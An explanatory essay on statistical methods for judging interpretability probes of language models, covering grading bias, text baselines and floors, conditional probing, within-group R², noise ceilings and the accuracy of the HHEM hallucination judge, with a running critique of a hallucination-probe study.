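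Random grading errors would push every method's AUROC towards 0.5 but mostly leave the ranking of methods unchanged. Errors that correlate with a method's scores are worse. ROUGE-L's F1 penalises long answers, as the Paris example shows, so a method that assigns more uncertainty to long answers would seem to detect errors when it is partly detecting length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), which studies this kind of bias, compared grading rules with human judgements of 450 answers, each rated by four people. Agreement with the humans changed sharply with the cut for ROUGE-L's F1 and for a measure based on sentence embeddings, but much less for ROUGE-L's recall, which doesn't penalise extra words, and for language-model judges. The language-model judges also agreed with the humans best.

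So a paper that cuts a similarity score should show results for several cuts and at least one other grading rule. Some papers can avoid the cut. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), which studies language models that mark students' work, also reports how often, in a pair of answers, the one with the larger error has the higher uncertainty. This measure extends AUROC to errors of different sizes. The corresponding figure for the hallucination probe is 67%, the share of pairs it ranks correctly in the jointly normal case.

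### Training on scores or on labels

To get a yes-or-no prediction, researchers can train the probe on the continuous score and apply a threshold afterwards, or cut the score first and train on the labels. If the scores are roughly normal and their relationship to the activations is weak and linear, the factor of 2/π applies to training as well, so fitting a probe to 1,006 median-split labels would be about as informative as fitting it to 640 continuous scores. Labels could still work better if the extreme scores are unreliable or the relationship is not linear.

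There is little direct evidence. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) trained a small network to predict whether a language model's next token would have low entropy, as part of a method for watermarking text. Training on labels gave higher accuracy than training on the entropy values for all three datasets, but the two accuracies measured different things. The network trained on labels only had to choose between two classes. For the regression version, the paper sorted the predicted and true entropies into bins 0.3 wide and counted a prediction as correct only if the bins matched, so a prediction of 0.95 for a true value of 0.85 would count as wrong. Applying the same low-entropy threshold to the regression's predictions would have made the comparison fair.

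Kossen and colleagues tried an intermediate option, using an S-shaped curve centred on the cut to turn each entropy into a number between 0 and 1, so that borderline questions received labels near 0.5. In early results, these soft labels worked no better than hard ones. This suggests that the cut did little harm, but training on the raw values could still help, because soft labels also compress the differences at both ends of the scale.

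Labels made by cutting a score have a clear disadvantage when the user needs probabilities. *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (2024) analyses using one model to label training data for another. Suppose the first model gives a certain kind of answer a 70% chance of being wrong. Cutting at 50% labels every such answer "wrong", so the second model learns to predict nearly 100%. If each label is instead drawn at random, with a 70% chance of "wrong", the second model can learn to predict 70%. The paper proves that with an ideal first model, the random labels give calibrated predictions and the labels from the cut do not.

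The same would happen to a probe trained on how often a language model gets each question wrong. If the model gets one question wrong in six of ten attempts and another in all ten, a cut at 0.5 gives both the same label, and nothing in the labels trains the probe to give them different probabilities. A fair comparison would be to train one probe on the scores and another on the labels, using the same examples, and evaluate both on the same held-out data by AUROC at the cut and by rank correlation with the full score.

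## Choosing the baselines the probe must beat

Always predicting the mean gives an R² of 0. This baseline is easy to beat because a network's activations contain a lot of information about its input, including trivial facts such as its length. A probe that only read article length from the activations might beat it, but this would be weak evidence that the network represents anything related to hallucination, since one could make the same predictions by counting words.

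*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) uses "floor" to mean the R² that simple inputs reach without the activations. Which inputs belong in the floor depends on what the researchers want to claim.

### What each baseline tests

| Baseline | What the predictor uses | What a probe that beats it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and topic | Number of words, a topic label | The activations hold more than the general type of text |
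| Word or character counts | How often each word or short string of letters occurs | The activations hold more than this predictor can learn from the wording |
| Static embeddings | One fixed vector per word, averaged over the text | Processing words in context adds something |
| Untrained network | Activations from the same network with random weights | Training matters, not just the network's structure |
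| Output probabilities | The probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote | The activations hold information that these probabilities lack |

Static embeddings give each word a single vector, which an algorithm learns from the words that tend to occur near that word in a large body of text. Averaging these vectors over a sentence ignores word order, and "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit".

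The choice between word counts and static embeddings can change the conclusion. Tagliabue and colleagues found that activations from 25 language models separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00. An independent review reached only 0.73 with keywords and concluded that vocabulary did not explain the separation. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, then reached 0.85 to 0.88 with averaged static embeddings. The language models still scored higher, but vocabulary explained much more than the keyword test had suggested.

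The table ranks the baselines only roughly by difficulty. To predict the locations of places around the world from their names, Garg used counts of two- to four-character strings and got an R² of 0.61, while Barenholtz used averaged static embeddings and got 0.50 to 0.59. A predictor trained on tens of thousands of names can learn which strings of letters go with which countries. With 1,006 articles, it would have much less chance to learn about rare words, and static embeddings could do better because they bring in knowledge from other text. The safest approach is to report several baselines and tune each as carefully as the probe.

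An untrained transformer can be a strong baseline because it still passes on information about which words it received. Garg cites earlier work that reached high accuracy with random networks. If a probe does as well on random weights as on trained ones, its success is no evidence that the network learned the property.

The model's output probabilities matter most as a baseline when the claim is that a probe can reveal something the model's output does not. For a summary, the usual measure is the average log-probability of its tokens, which takes almost no extra compute because the model calculates these probabilities anyway. The comparison is unfair to a probe that uses only the article, because the baseline also uses the summary. Such a probe could do worse than the baseline and still be useful for giving a warning before the model starts writing.

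### Control tasks and shuffled scores

A flexible probe may succeed because it has learned the task from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the researcher gives each distinct word a random label and uses that label wherever the word occurs. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them on new sentences must have memorised which label goes with which word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe does almost equally well on both, its selectivity is low and its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

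For a continuous score, the researcher can train the probe on random numbers instead and compare its R² with the R² on the real score. This control only works if the random numbers are assigned to something that appears in both the training and test data. Each article in the hallucination study appears once, so assigning a random number to each article would be like shuffling the scores in a permutation test. Assigning one to each topic would be more informative. If a probe predicted those numbers well, topic would be easy to predict from the activations, and the baseline should include it.

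Shuffling tests a weaker claim than a control task or a floor does. When Lee and Vijayan shuffled the answers in their regressions on antonyms and other word pairs, R² fell almost to 0. That rules out chance as the explanation for the original R², but shuffling also destroys any trivial link between questions and answers. Each of their prompts contained five worked examples in a row. If a direction in the activations tracked position in the prompt, the third example's question and answer would have similar values along it, and R² could be high even if the direction had nothing to do with antonyms.

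Lee and Vijayan ran another control in which they replaced each answer with a neutral token from the same prompt, such as a line break, and R² was again close to 0. This makes it unlikely that the regression merely identified the prompt, but it doesn't clearly rule out an effect of position. Shuffling the answers only among examples in the same position would rule that out. As a different kind of evidence, they found that disturbing the three directions with the highest R² usually changed the model's answers.

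### Conditional probing

Fitting one predictor to the simple inputs and another to the activations, then comparing their R² values, can hide what the activations add. Suppose a hallucination score is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, one determined by the article's length and the other by how ambiguous it is. Length alone gives an R² of 0.5. Activations that captured ambiguity perfectly but contained nothing about length would also give 0.5. They would seem no better than a word count, even though a predictor using both would reach 1.

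Hewitt and colleagues introduced conditional probing in 2021 to solve this problem. The researcher fits one predictor to the baseline inputs O and another to O together with the activations H:

gain = R²(O, H) − R²(O)

In the example, the gain is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The original method measures the gain in predictive information, using the log-probability the probe gives to the correct answer. Garg shows why this becomes a difference in R² for a continuous score. If the probe's output is the centre of a normal curve with a fixed variance of 1/2, the negative log-probability of the true score y is (y − ŷ)² plus a constant. The information the activations provide is therefore the fall in mean squared error, and dividing it by the variance of the score gives the gain in R².

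Hewitt and colleagues used a network's own word embeddings as the baseline. According to Garg, deeper layers added more than separate comparisons had indicated, because separate comparisons penalise a layer for losing information about individual words even if it has added information about context.

A combined predictor might use one baseline column for length and 16,384 activation features. If ridge regression applies the same penalty to all of them, it shrinks the weight on length too, and the combined predictor may do worse than length alone. Leaving the baseline columns unpenalised helps prevent this, but the held-out gain can still be slightly negative when the extra features add more noise than information.

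Molinari and colleagues mixed the two kinds of comparison in their study of the robot model OpenVLA, because their best activation probe could use the activations either alone or together with the baseline input embeddings. That probe beat the baseline in every comparison, which suggests that the network's layers make upcoming changes in the scene easier to predict. The researchers also say the comparison isolates the "causal effect" of the model's computations. It is evidence about whether those computations produced the information, but it can't show that the model uses the information to move the arm.

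### Placing a score between a floor and a ceiling

The gain depends on how much there was left to predict. If the simple inputs already reach 0.85 and no predictor could exceed 0.90, a gain of 0.04 is nearly all that was possible. Garg therefore adds a ceiling, the best R² that any predictor could reach from the full input, and calls the gap between floor and ceiling the headroom. The normalised score is

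U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 for a probe at the floor, 1 for a probe at the ceiling, and negative for a probe below the floor. Garg also defines a conditional version, which replaces the probe's R² with R²(O, H). With unlimited data and ideal predictors, this version is never lower than U, so U may underestimate what the activations add but can't overestimate it.

Garg tested the idea on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. Each network received every study's result and sampling variance, but not the heterogeneity, meaning how much the true effects differed between studies. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight the studies should get, which depends on the sampling variances and the heterogeneity. The floor used only the sampling variances, while the ceiling also used the studies' results, which give some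 information about the heterogeneity. The data came from a known formula, so Garg could calculate both exactly.

| | Familiar data | Data with relatively more sampling noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The unfamiliar data was noisier and contained less information about the heterogeneity. R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the probe recovered about the same share of the available information, so the fall doesn't show that the network's internal representation failed. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading here because it measures the gain but not the headroom. With linear predictors throughout, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

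The floor made the larger difference in a test of scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. The target depended partly on how much a gene's activity varies between cells and partly on sequencing depth, a technical property of the measurement. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but sequencing depth alone gave 0.60 and 0.13. The probe's U was therefore 0.57 and 0.52, a much smaller gap between the datasets than the gap in R².

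### Published probes against a floor

Garg then computed floors for four well-known studies of language models. In one, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to predict the locations of places and the dates of people, works and headlines from Llama-2's activations for their names. Garg computed the floor using only the counts of two- to four-character strings in the same names, with the same split into training and test data. The ceiling is set at 1.

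| Target | Floor | Probe's R², 7B model | Probe's R², 70B model | U, 7B | U, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

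Spelling accounts for a large part of the R² for world and US places, but the probes still recover 63% to 77% of the headroom. For New York City they do no better than spelling. The floor's 95% interval is 0.29 to 0.37, and the larger model's 0.36 is inside it while the smaller model's 0.22 is below it. Many of the city's place names contain a borough or a number, which a predictor can use without any other information about the city. The larger model might represent the city better than the smaller one, as Gurnee and Tegmark suggested, or its activations might just preserve these clues better.

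The second study used a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, where placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. Li and colleagues had reported that probes could read the state of the board from its activations. Garg's baseline recorded which player had placed each disc and ignored all flips. It was 80% accurate, while a linear probe trained to predict whether each square was black, white or empty was only 74% accurate. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", which Nanda and colleagues had proposed, a linear probe reached 99% and the baseline reached 81%. Conditional probing gave similar results, with a gain of about zero for the colour labels and 18 points for the relative labels.

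Probes that separate true statements from false ones can be compared with a baseline that uses only word and character counts. This baseline was close to guessing on most datasets, but it was 97% and 99% accurate on two datasets that compare numbers. High accuracy from a probe trained and tested on either of those two is therefore little evidence that it detects more than wording. Transfer between datasets was much better evidence. Probes trained on the number comparisons were 97% accurate on translations from Spanish, while the baseline trained and tested the same way was 49% accurate.

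The fourth study used probes to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. A baseline that used counts of words and characters in the conversations reached 92% to 98%. Language models wrote these conversations while playing users with the relevant attributes, so the wording revealed the attributes. The chat model may still represent its user, but these data can't establish that it does.

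#### How far to trust the normalised scores

*How High Is 0.6?* is a preprint by a single independent researcher. Its most exact results come from small networks and artificial data, where the floor and ceiling follow from the formula that generated the data. The language models have no such formula. Except for Othello, where the moves fully determine the board, Garg set the ceiling to 1 because there was no way to estimate it. This can make a positive U too low, but not too high. The floor could make a published U too high, because a better text predictor would raise the floor and lower U.

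U is also unstable when the headroom is small. For users' education, the probe's accuracy (96%) was about one point below the floor (97%), but U was −0.24. In such cases, it is more sensible to compare the two accuracies directly.

The result depends most on which information the floor uses. In Othello, a floor that used only the move number and the position of the square reached 62%, and against it the linear probe for black, white and empty had a U of 0.33. Adding information about recent moves lowered U to 0.24, and adding disc placement lowered it to −0.30. A researcher who chose the floor after seeing these results could report whichever conclusion was more convenient. Garg recommends declaring the floor before looking at the probe's scores, and reporting a series of floors, each adding information to the last, when no single choice is clearly right.

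Even a high U doesn't show what kind of knowledge the activations contain. Barenholtz reran the place probes on static vectors for Wikipedia entities, where Paris in France and Paris in Texas have separate vectors. These reached an R² of 0.79 for latitude and longitude, while Llama-2-7B reached 0.89 and 0.90 on the same places. With 0.79 as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, Llama-2's U would be about 0.5, down from 0.70 with the spelling floor, though the two U values don't cover exactly the same places. A static vector doesn't change with context, so most of what the probe found could come from which words tend to appear with which place.

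The comparison somewhat favors the entity vectors, because each one already stands for a specific place and they come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Llama-2 was still much more precise, with a median error of 758 km compared with 2,448 km, a difference that barely shows in the R² values. Barenholtz presents the entity vectors as proof that word associations can support such predictions, and does not conclude that language models lack a map of the world.

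### Differences between groups

A probe can reach a respectable R² just by recognising which group an example belongs to. Suppose a researcher collects three summaries written under a strict instruction and three written under a loose one. The strict summaries score 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the loose ones score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A probe that detects only the instruction predicts 0.3 for every strict summary and 0.6 for every loose one. Its squared errors add up to 0.36, compared with 0.495 for always predicting the overall mean of 0.45, so

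R² = 1 − 0.36 / 0.495 = 0.27

This R² is about the same as the hallucination probe's, but the invented probe can't distinguish a good summary from a bad one written under the same instruction.

R² splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them. If η² is the share of the scores' variance that lies between groups,

R² = η² R²_between + (1 − η²) R²_within

R²_between compares each group's average prediction with its average score. R²_within compares individual predictions with scores after subtracting their respective group averages. In the example, η² is 0.27, R²_between is 1 and R²_within is 0. A probe with 0.27 for both R²_between and R²_within would have the same overall R² but be far more useful for choosing among summaries written under the same instruction.

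When η² is close to 1, the overall R² depends very little on how well a probe predicts differences within groups. In the data that Barenholtz re-examined, countries account for about 96% of the variance in latitude. Always predicting the country's average latitude therefore gives an R² of 0.96, and perfect predictions within every country would add only 0.04. The probe on Llama-2-7B gets 0.88, and within countries its predictions correlate with the true latitudes at just 0.35.

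Barenholtz also replaced each of the probe's predictions with its average prediction for that country. This removed all variation within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93. By the formula above, the probe's R²_within must have been roughly −1. Its predictions within a country were slightly informative but far too spread out. Similarly, the century accounts for nearly all the variation in the years historical figures died. An oracle given only the century gets an R² of 1.00 after rounding, while the probe gets 0.78 and has a correlation of 0.12 within centuries.

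But a probe's weak performance within groups doesn't prove that the activations lack the finer information. Training minimises the total error, and nearly all of that error lies between countries here, so learning the differences within countries would barely reduce it. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that country labels could linearly predict, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. The new probe's R² was about 0, but within countries its predictions correlated with latitude at 0.55. Researchers who want to know about differences within groups should therefore train a probe on those differences.

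Reporting R²_within is closely related to conditional probing with the group label as the baseline. Whether the baseline should include that label depends on how the probe will be used. A company that wants to detect risky prompts may want a probe that distinguishes prompt types. If the company already knows which prompt it used, the label belongs in the baseline. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 Anthropic paper that scores how prone a model is to hallucinate, reports correlations both across and within prompt types, so readers can use whichever suits their purpose.

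Holding out whole groups tests whether the probe has learned a relationship that extends to new groups. When Barenholtz held out each continent in turn, the Llama-2 probe's R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Probes on the static embeddings also failed this test. A probe with a general map of the world should have done better, though extrapolating to an unseen continent is hard for any linear regression.

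### Baselines for the hallucinated summaries

Suresh and colleagues report no simple-text baseline for their continuous hallucination score, and compare the R² of 0.271 only with chance. They compare their method with five others on benchmarks where answers are either right or wrong. All five use the model's output or its internal states while generating that output, and none tests how well the wording of the question predicts a wrong answer.

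Some of these comparisons are also closer than the paper's summary suggests. On TriviaQA, the layer 11 probe had an AUROC of 0.708, against 0.689 for lexical similarity, which measures how alike several sampled answers are in wording. The standard deviation across folds was more than 0.02 for both. On CoQA, lexical similarity scored higher than the probe, at 0.664 against 0.539. The probe also learned from labelled examples, whereas the other methods need no such training. A classifier trained on word counts from the same questions would be a fairer baseline.

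The layer 1 probes are the closest thing in the paper to a word baseline, because features that early in the network probably follow individual words and short phrases. On TriviaQA, the layer 1 probe had an AUROC of 0.663, about three-quarters of the way from chance to layer 11's result. On the version of TruthfulQA with one correct option per question, layers 1 and 11 both had 0.611. Much of the information the probes used on these benchmarks therefore seems to have been available before the middle layers, where the researchers locate "conceptual wandering".

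#### Why article length matters here

Length is a particular concern because the researchers kept each feature's largest value over all the tokens in an article. Suppose a feature has a 1 in 500 chance of being active on any token, independently of the other tokens. It will be active at least once in 33% of articles with 200 tokens and 86% of those with 1,000. The features table has 16,384 columns, so a weighted sum of them could probably estimate article length very well even if none of the features represented length.

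If length correlated with the hallucination score at 0.3, it would give an R² of 0.09 on its own. Length would need a correlation of 0.52 to account for the whole 0.271. The probe's failure at layer 18 is some evidence against length as the explanation, since taking the largest value should make length detectable at every layer, but that probe may have failed for other reasons.

The researchers could add another one-number baseline, the number of active features, which did as well as the full pattern in the image experiment. They don't report this count for the summaries, and they would need to adjust it for length, for the reason above.

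#### A set of floors for this study

A reasonable test would use the same 1,006 articles and the same ten folds, and would build up the floor in stages:

1. Fit a regression to the length of the article, its logarithm and the number of sentences.
2. Add the article's topic and, if known, the publication it came from.
3. Add word and character counts, using ridge regression or the same four-component PLS as the probe.
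4. Add the average static embedding of the article's words.
5. Add the layer 11 features to each of these floors and record the gain in R², with a margin of error from resampling the articles.

A further run with an untrained copy of Gemma, with random weights, would test whether Gemma's training matters. Because the probe uses autoencoder features, the researcher would have to train a new autoencoder on the untrained copy's activations. Using the raw activations of both networks would take less work but would not test the published probe. The average log-probability of each summary would be the natural output baseline.

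Suppose the best text floor had an R² of 0.20. With the ceiling set to 1, which is surely too high for a noisy score from HHEM, the probe's U would be 0.071/0.80, about 0.09. With a floor of 0.05, U would be 0.23. The probe's R² is the same in both cases, but with the higher floor a researcher could predict most of what the probe predicts from the text alone. That would be fine for an early warning system, which might as well use the text predictor because it needs less compute, but it would undermine the paper's more interesting suggestion that the pattern of concepts inside the network explains why summaries go wrong.

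The experiment in which the researchers switched off ten features doesn't fill this gap, because it needs a baseline too. The average score fell by 0.19, but the test included only the 252 worst summaries. When a group has been selected for extreme scores, almost any change that produces a new summary will tend to lower the average, just as retaking a test tends to raise the marks of those who did worst. Switching off ten other features that are active about as often would show how much of the 0.19 drop is specific to the ones chosen using the probe, but the researchers don't report doing this.

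## Estimating the ceiling set by noise in the score

Even a perfect probe can fall short of an R² of 1, because part of the score may be random. A question with an error score of 0.3 from ten sampled answers might get 0.2 or 0.5 from another ten. The activations for the question contain no information about which answers the sampling will produce. The noise ceiling is the best R² any predictor could reach despite this randomness, and it can replace the ceiling of 1 that Garg used for language models.

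### The part of the score that would recur

Suppose each observed score is a repeatable part plus noise that averages zero. A predictor that knew the repeatable part exactly would be wrong only by the noise, so its mean squared error would equal the noise variance. Its R² would be

ceiling = 1 − (noise variance) / (variance of the observed scores)

This is also the score's reliability, the share of its variance that would recur if the researcher measured it again. *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise* (Li, Zrimec et al., 2019) derives the formula and checks it in simulations, where trained models' R² came close to the ceiling but did not clearly exceed it.

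They then applied it to a database of 5,343 enzymes and the temperatures at which each works best. From enzymes that several laboratories had measured, they estimated that the noise had a standard deviation of 7.84 °C. The recorded temperatures had a standard deviation of 16.32 °C, so the ceiling on R² was 1 − 7.84²/16.32², or 0.77. Their best model reached an R² of 0.42, about 55% of the ceiling.

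Adding the temperature at which each organism grows best raised R² to 0.56, which was 71% of the ceiling. This ceiling was slightly different because the temperature was missing for many of the enzymes. Removing doubtful measurements then raised R² to 0.61, but the ceiling also rose, so R² was still 71% of it. The second improvement therefore seems to come from less noise in the measurements rather than from a model that captured more of what was predictable.

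A repeated measurement underestimates the ceiling. Fariselli and colleagues had earlier proposed that no model could predict an experiment's results better than a second run of the same experiment. But the second run has noise of its own, so its errors in predicting the first have twice the noise variance of a single run. For the enzymes, that would give an R² of only 0.54. Models in simulations by Li and colleagues exceeded the proposed limit, and a good probe could also predict a score better than a second measurement does.

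### Scores based on sampled answers

When the score is the share of M sampled answers that are wrong, a researcher can calculate the noise directly. Let p be the model's true error rate on a question, which is the share it would get wrong over unlimited samples. Each answer is then like a toss of a biased coin, and the share of wrong answers varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/M. The law of total variance adds this noise, averaged over questions, to the variance of the true rates:

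Var(score) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/M

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the same law to work out how uncertain a model's average score on a benchmark is, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance. Both parts add uncertainty to a benchmark average. For a probe, the variance between questions is the signal and only the sampling variance is noise, so

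ceiling = Var(p) / (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/M)

This becomes very simple if the error rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters a and b give a mean of a/(a + b), and the rates cluster more tightly around that mean as a + b grows. The two quantities in the ceiling are

Var(p) = ab / ((a + b)²(a + b + 1))

E[p(1 − p)] = ab / ((a + b)(a + b + 1))

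The second is a + b times the first, so Var(p) cancels and leaves

ceiling = M / (M + a + b)

| Error rates across questions | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform from 0 to 1, Beta(1, 1) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Average 10%, nearly all below 30%, Beta(1, 9) | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Average 10%, most near 0% but some far higher, Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

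An R² of 0.27 would be about 81% of the ceiling with uniform rates and one answer per question, but only 33% with ten answers. If the rates follow Beta(1, 9), it would be 54% of the ceiling with ten answers per question and three times the ceiling with one. In that last case, the researcher should look for a leak between training and test data, unless the test set was tiny.

Two sets of questions with the same average error rate can have different ceilings. The last two rows both average 10%, but the ceiling is much higher in the last one because its questions differ more from each other.

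Nobody needs to assume a beta distribution to estimate the ceiling. If the observed scores have mean m and variance V, the noise variance is approximately

(m(1 − m) − V) / (M − 1)

For example, if scores based on ten answers per question have a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.06, the noise variance is (0.24 − 0.06)/9 = 0.02. The ceiling is 1 − 0.02/0.06, or 0.67. A reader can estimate the ceiling for a published probe if the paper reports the number of answers per question and the mean and standard deviation of the scores. With one answer per question, the formula becomes 0/0, because you can't estimate how much the answers to a question vary from a single answer.

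### Measuring the score twice

Many scores, such as semantic entropy, have no such formula. The general method is to measure the score twice on the same examples:

1. Split the samples for each example at random into two equal halves and compute a score from each half.
2. Correlate the two sets of scores across examples to get the split-half correlation, ρ.
3. Correct ρ with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2ρ/(1 + ρ), to get the reliability of the score based on all the samples.
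4. Repeat with many random splits and average the corrected values.
5. Divide the probe's R² by this reliability.

The correction is needed because each half contains fewer samples than the full score and is therefore noisier. If the signal has variance S and each half adds independent noise of variance N, the correlation between the halves is ρ = S/(S + N). Averaging the halves cuts the noise variance to N/2, so the signal's share of the full score's variance is S/(S + N/2), which equals 2ρ/(1 + ρ). With uniformly distributed error rates and ten answers, each half has five answers and ρ is 5/7, or 0.71. The formula then gives 0.83, which matches the table.

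Splitting the ten answers in half works less well for semantic entropy, because the entropy of five answers can't exceed 1.61, while that of ten can reach 2.30. Drawing a second set of ten answers is safer. The correlation between the entropies from the two sets is then the reliability, with no correction needed.

The highest R² a probe can reach equals the reliability of the score, and the highest correlation is the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.25, the best possible probe has an R² of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.5. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, note that researchers who predict brain activity often leave out the square root when they work with correlations. In this example, they would divide the correlation by 0.25 instead of 0.5, which would double the probe's normalised score.

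*TRIBE* (2025), which describes a network that predicts brain scans of people watching films, makes the opposite mistake. The network's predictions had a normalised correlation of 0.54, computed correctly with the square root, but the paper states that the network "captures 54% of explainable variance". The share of explainable variance is the square of that correlation, about 29%.

### How the corrected figure can mislead

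The probe's R² is divided by the estimated ceiling, so an estimate that is too low makes the probe look better than it is. This can easily happen by chance. Suppose a researcher has 100 questions, a split-half correlation of 0.30 and a probe with an R² of 0.15. The estimated ceiling is 0.46, so the probe seems to reach a third of it. But the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.12 to 0.48, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.65, and the probe's share of it anywhere from 70% to 23%.

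Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) faced an extreme form of this problem in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*. They estimated a ceiling for each small region of the brain from ten repeats of one story, and in some noisy regions the predictions scored above the ceiling. To limit this error, they raised every correlation ceiling below 0.25 to 0.25. A researcher with a single probe could instead report the interval for the ceiling, or collect more samples if the estimate is very low.

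#### When the repeats differ

Maier and colleagues show mathematically that the split-half method also underestimates the ceiling when the repeats come from different sources, such as different people's brains, and each source responds consistently in its own way. The method counts these consistent differences as noise even though a model might predict them, and more examples would not fix the error. They confirmed the underestimate in simulations, where they knew the true ceiling. Their recordings of real brains showed similar patterns but could not confirm the size of the error.

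The estimated ceiling can also be too low when the target is the average rating of two judge models. Suppose 50% of the variance in each judge's ratings is common to both, 30% reflects that judge's own consistent preferences and 20% is random. The judges' ratings then correlate at 0.50, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives a ceiling of 0.67. But a probe could in principle learn both sets of preferences, and then the true ceiling for the average rating is 0.87. A probe with an R² of 0.40 would seem to reach 60% of the ceiling but would actually reach 46%.

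Errors that the repeats share make the estimated ceiling too high for any probe that can't predict those errors. If the answer key is wrong for some questions, both halves of the samples receive the same wrong grades, and the split-half method counts the agreement as signal. The probe then looks worse than it should.

When a researcher has only a lower bound on the ceiling, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the uncorrected score to the score divided by that bound, capped at 1. For the probe of two judges, the interval would be 0.40 to 0.60, which includes the correct value of 0.46.

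#### An ideal target

Dividing by the reliability doesn't improve any of the probe's predictions. It estimates what R² would be if the scores contained no noise, and whether that is relevant depends on the use. Take a probe with an R² of 0.27 on scores from ten answers, with uniform error rates:

| What the probe has to predict | R² |
| --- | --- |
| The true error rate on each question | 0.33 |
| The share of ten answers that are wrong | 0.27 |
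| Whether one answer is wrong | 0.11 |

A researcher studying whether activations contain information about the error rate can fairly cite 0.33. Someone who wants a warning about a particular answer gets the performance in the last row, because the randomness of that answer is part of what they want to predict.

Dividing by the reliability of the test scores also doesn't correct for noise in the training scores, which makes the probe's weights less accurate. A probe trained on scores from a hundred answers per question might predict the same true error rates better than one trained on scores from ten.

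### Why sampling noise can't explain the missing 73%

In the hallucination study, Suresh and colleagues ran Gemma at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token. A second run on the same article should therefore produce the same summary, apart from rare numerical differences between computers. HHEM has no random step either, so it should give that summary the same score. The run-to-run reliability of the score is then 1, and dividing by it leaves R² at 0.271. The probe must be missing the other 73% of the variance for reasons other than run-to-run noise, such as too few training articles or a relationship that a weighted sum of these features can't capture.

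An R² of 1 is still unrealistic. When two words are almost equally probable early in a summary, a tiny difference can decide which one Gemma writes and change the rest of the summary. The article determines the outcome, but a linear probe is unlikely to predict it.

The ceiling also changes if the claim is about an article's general tendency to produce hallucinations, because the summary at temperature 0 is only one of many that Gemma could have written. To estimate the reliability of a single summary's score as a measure of that tendency, the researchers could generate several summaries per article, by sampling or by rewording the prompt, and compute the share of the variance in scores that lies between articles. If the reliability were 0.5, and the probe predicted none of the variation specific to the one summary, the probe would account for 54% of the variance in the underlying tendency.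 Suresh and colleagues suggest studying the effect of temperature, and such an experiment would supply the data for this estimate.

### Errors that the judge repeats

Repeated measurements reveal only the errors that vary between them, so they miss any mistake that a judge model makes every time.

Suppose that 50% of the variance in a judge's scores reflects real hallucination, 30% comes from a tendency to mark down summaries of long articles, and 20% is random. The reliability is 0.80, because the length bias repeats when the judge rescores the same summaries. A probe that detected only article length could reach an R² of 0.30, or 38% of the 0.80 ceiling, without predicting hallucination. Unlike random error, this bias doesn't lower the ceiling, and a probe can easily learn it.

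Systematic error affects R² only if it varies between items. If a judge rates every summary 0.1 too high, the mean shifts but R² stays the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this distinction formally. When a study uses only one judge model, the judge's overall leniency doesn't add to the variance, but its extra leniency towards particular items does. Researchers need a second judge or human ratings to separate that extra leniency from real differences between the items.

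#### How well HHEM agrees with people

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared the open version of HHEM-2.1, which Suresh and colleagues cite, with human labels on four sets of summaries. Several of the benchmark's researchers work for Vectara, which makes HHEM, but the results are unfavorable to the model.

| Human-labelled summaries | HHEM's balanced accuracy |
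| --- | --- |
| AggreFact, written by older models | 76.6% |
| TofuEval, summaries of meetings | 69.4% |
| RAGTruth, written by newer models | 64.4% |
| FaithBench, chosen to be difficult | 52.6% |
| Average | 65.8% |

Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. The RAGTruth figure may be inflated, since HHEM's training data included other examples from RAGTruth. According to the documentation for Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*, HHEM caught only 32% of the hallucinated summaries in that set. Its balanced accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the faithful ones. So when HHEM flagged a summary in this set, it was usually right, but the lack of a flag was weak evidence that a summary was faithful.

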